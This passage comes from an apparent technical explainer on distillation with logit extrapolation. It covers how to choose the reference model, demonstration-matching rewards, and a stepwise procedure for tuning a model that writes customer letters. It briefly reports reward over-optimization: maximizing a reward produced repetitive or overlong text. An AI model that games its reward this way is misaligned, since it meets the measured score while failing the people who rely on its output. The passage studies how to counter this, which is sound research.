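| No extrapolation | 34.22% |

Extrapolation contributed 13 points, far more than any other part, and the hard limit contributed almost four. The limit was active at more than 60% of positions early in training and typically at about a third later.

D²-OPD also produced shorter answers than extrapolation at λ = 1.25. With the second and third pairs, answers from several other methods came close to the limit of 31,744 tokens, but those from D²-OPD did not. Fang, Wang and Pei suggest that a fixed λ may lengthen answers by amplifying overestimated rare tokens that prolong or repeat the reasoning. Students trained with D²-OPD had some of the most varied next-token choices, so the method didn't gain accuracy by narrowing the output.

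The distance limit still needs tuning. With the first pair, accuracy stayed between 45.0% and 47.8% over nine combinations of settings. With the third, it rose from 43.2% at ε = 1 to 46.3% at 4, 47.1% at 8 and 48.5% at 16, the largest value tried, so the best value could be higher. At ε = 16, the target may put all its probability on a token to which the tuned model gives a probability of only one in nine million, so for most tokens this is hardly a limit. Fang, Wang and Pei chose ε = 4 for the third pair because it made the limit active about as often as with the first. A developer can check how often the limit is active during training without test scores, but this doesn't show which habits are getting stronger.

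### Which model should be the reference?

When the student is smaller than the tuned model and λ isn't 1, it matters whether the reference is the student's starting point or the tuned model's own base. Yang and colleagues call the switch to the tuned model's base "reward correction", because it adds a term to the log ratio that removes the differences between the two starting models:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}}{p_{\text{student's start}}}+\log\frac{p_{\text{student's start}}}{p_{\text{tuned model's base}}}=\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}}{p_{\text{tuned model's base}}}.$$

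They tested the correction with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and their own tuned 4-billion-parameter models, for which they had the base models. It improved average accuracy in both mathematics and programming.

Other results are less clear. When Fang, Wang and Pei used only one reference, the student's starting point did slightly better than the tuned model's base, but the gap was less than a point between single runs, which means little. With their third pair, the student's starting point was the only reference available, and λ = 1.25 did 5 points worse than ordinary distillation.

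Li, Chen and colleagues tested their activation method with an unrelated model of the same architecture in place of the real base. Extrapolating away from the unrelated model gave 54.8%, close to the 54.5% without extrapolation, whereas extrapolating away from the real base gave 56.4%. The reference should therefore be the model that fine-tuning started from, or at least a closely related model.

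A cleaner signal can still make habits grow more, because the base rate in the ceiling formula is the rate in whichever model serves as the reference. Suppose the tuned model uses a phrase in 20% of letters, its own base in 1% and the student in 10%. λ can reach 1.35 before the phrase passes 25% of letters if the reference is the student's starting point, but only 1.09 if it is the tuned model's base. A developer who switches references should recalculate every ceiling.

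The choice of reference could also keep particular habits from being exaggerated. If the reference already opens letters with "Thank you for your patience" as often as the tuned model does, the log ratio barely rewards the opening, and raising λ hardly changes how often it appears. A checkpoint from partway through fine-tuning does this for habits the model learns early. A company might make its own reference by fine-tuning the base model on letters with the correspondent's manner but without the company's facts. This is an inference from the formula, and none of the experiments described here tested it.

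### Matching the demonstrations' score

Another approach is to change what the policy aims for. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to score as high as the demonstrations and no higher. For each prompt *x*, they compared the policy's reply *y* with a demonstration *y*_d and used the reward

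$$-\big[R(x,y)-R(x,y_d)\big]^2,$$

where *R* is the original reward. This peaks when the two scores are equal, so a reply that scores too high loses as much as one that scores too low by the same amount.

One of their experiments used a reward close to the log ratio. Llama 2 7B continued Wikipedia passages, and the reward was the average log probability per token that a frozen copy of the model assigned to the continuation. Maximizing this reward produced repetitive text that averaged −0.19, higher than the real passages. Training the model to match the real passages' reward instead brought its average within about 1% of theirs, even in continuations longer than any in training. A language model rated these continuations more natural than the original model's.

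Matching also removed the need to tune a KL penalty. When Rita and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews, maximizing a sentiment score without a penalty gave very high scores and unnatural text. With a penalty, a coefficient of 0.1 produced the best reviews according to a judge model, and a coefficient of 0.3 gave scores closest to those of the demonstrations. Finding these values required training with several coefficients.

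Matching the demonstrations on one score doesn't control other properties, such as length. In a summarization task, the policy's average score was 4.17, close to the demonstrations' 4.14, but its summaries averaged 138 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 40. After Rita and colleagues added length as a second score to match, the summaries averaged 39 tokens and scored 4.23.

Matching the log ratio this way would have the same problem. Using the earlier rates, and counting only the returns address, the thank-you opening and any mention of the postal strike, a demonstration with the address but no opening scores about 3.6. A reply that has the opening and mentions the strike, but omits the address, scores about 4.1. The two would count as almost equally good matches, although the second leaves the customer without an address. The company would need to match important features separately,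 as Rita and colleagues did with length. It should also take the target scores from letters outside the fine-tuning set, since the tuned model may have partly memorized the letters it trained on, which would give them unusually high log ratios.

### A procedure for the letters

The evidence supports a cautious procedure, though no experiment has tested all of it together.

1. **List the features to watch.** Include the correspondent's habits, facts the letters must get right, accidents such as the postal strike, and control features that shouldn't change. Comparing the two models' token probabilities can reveal features that nobody thought to list. Auditors have tested such comparisons for finding traces of fine-tuning, but using them to choose λ is an inference.

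2. **Measure the features and calculate the ceilings.** Sample letters from the base and tuned models in response to the same mail, set limits using the held-out letters, and apply the formula. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested the underlying formula on a planted error and found it roughly right at λ = 1 and 1.4. Applying it to a writing style is an inference. They also recommend measuring how often the student already makes each of the teacher's errors.

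3. **Train at λ = 1 first.** This shows how far training alone moves the policy, including any increase in length. If the policy at λ = 1 already meets the company's requirements, there is no reason to go further.

4. **Raise λ in small steps.** Steps of 0.05 are an inference from the formula. For a habit at 1% in the base model and 20% in the tuned model, the first two steps give 23% and 26%, while going straight to 1.25 gives 36%. Train more than once at each strength, because runs that differ only in random seed can end very differently. Save checkpoints too, since Li, Chen and colleagues' runs at 1.25 and 1.5 peaked by step 150 of 500 and then declined.

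5. **Check sampled letters and their length.** Sample at the temperature that customers will get instead of using greedy decoding, count unreadable letters as failures, and record how many letters reach the length limit. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested each of these checks and found that leaving them out could hide an error or reverse the apparent effect of λ.

6. **Stop when a feature passes its limit, even if the overall score is still rising.** Go back to the previous strength. This rule is an inference, since the experiments described here chose λ by accuracy or by judges' preferences, both of which can keep improving while a habit becomes excessive. If the returns address still appears too rarely at that point, the company should add more letters containing the address to the fine-tuning data, because a higher λ would also increase the thanks.
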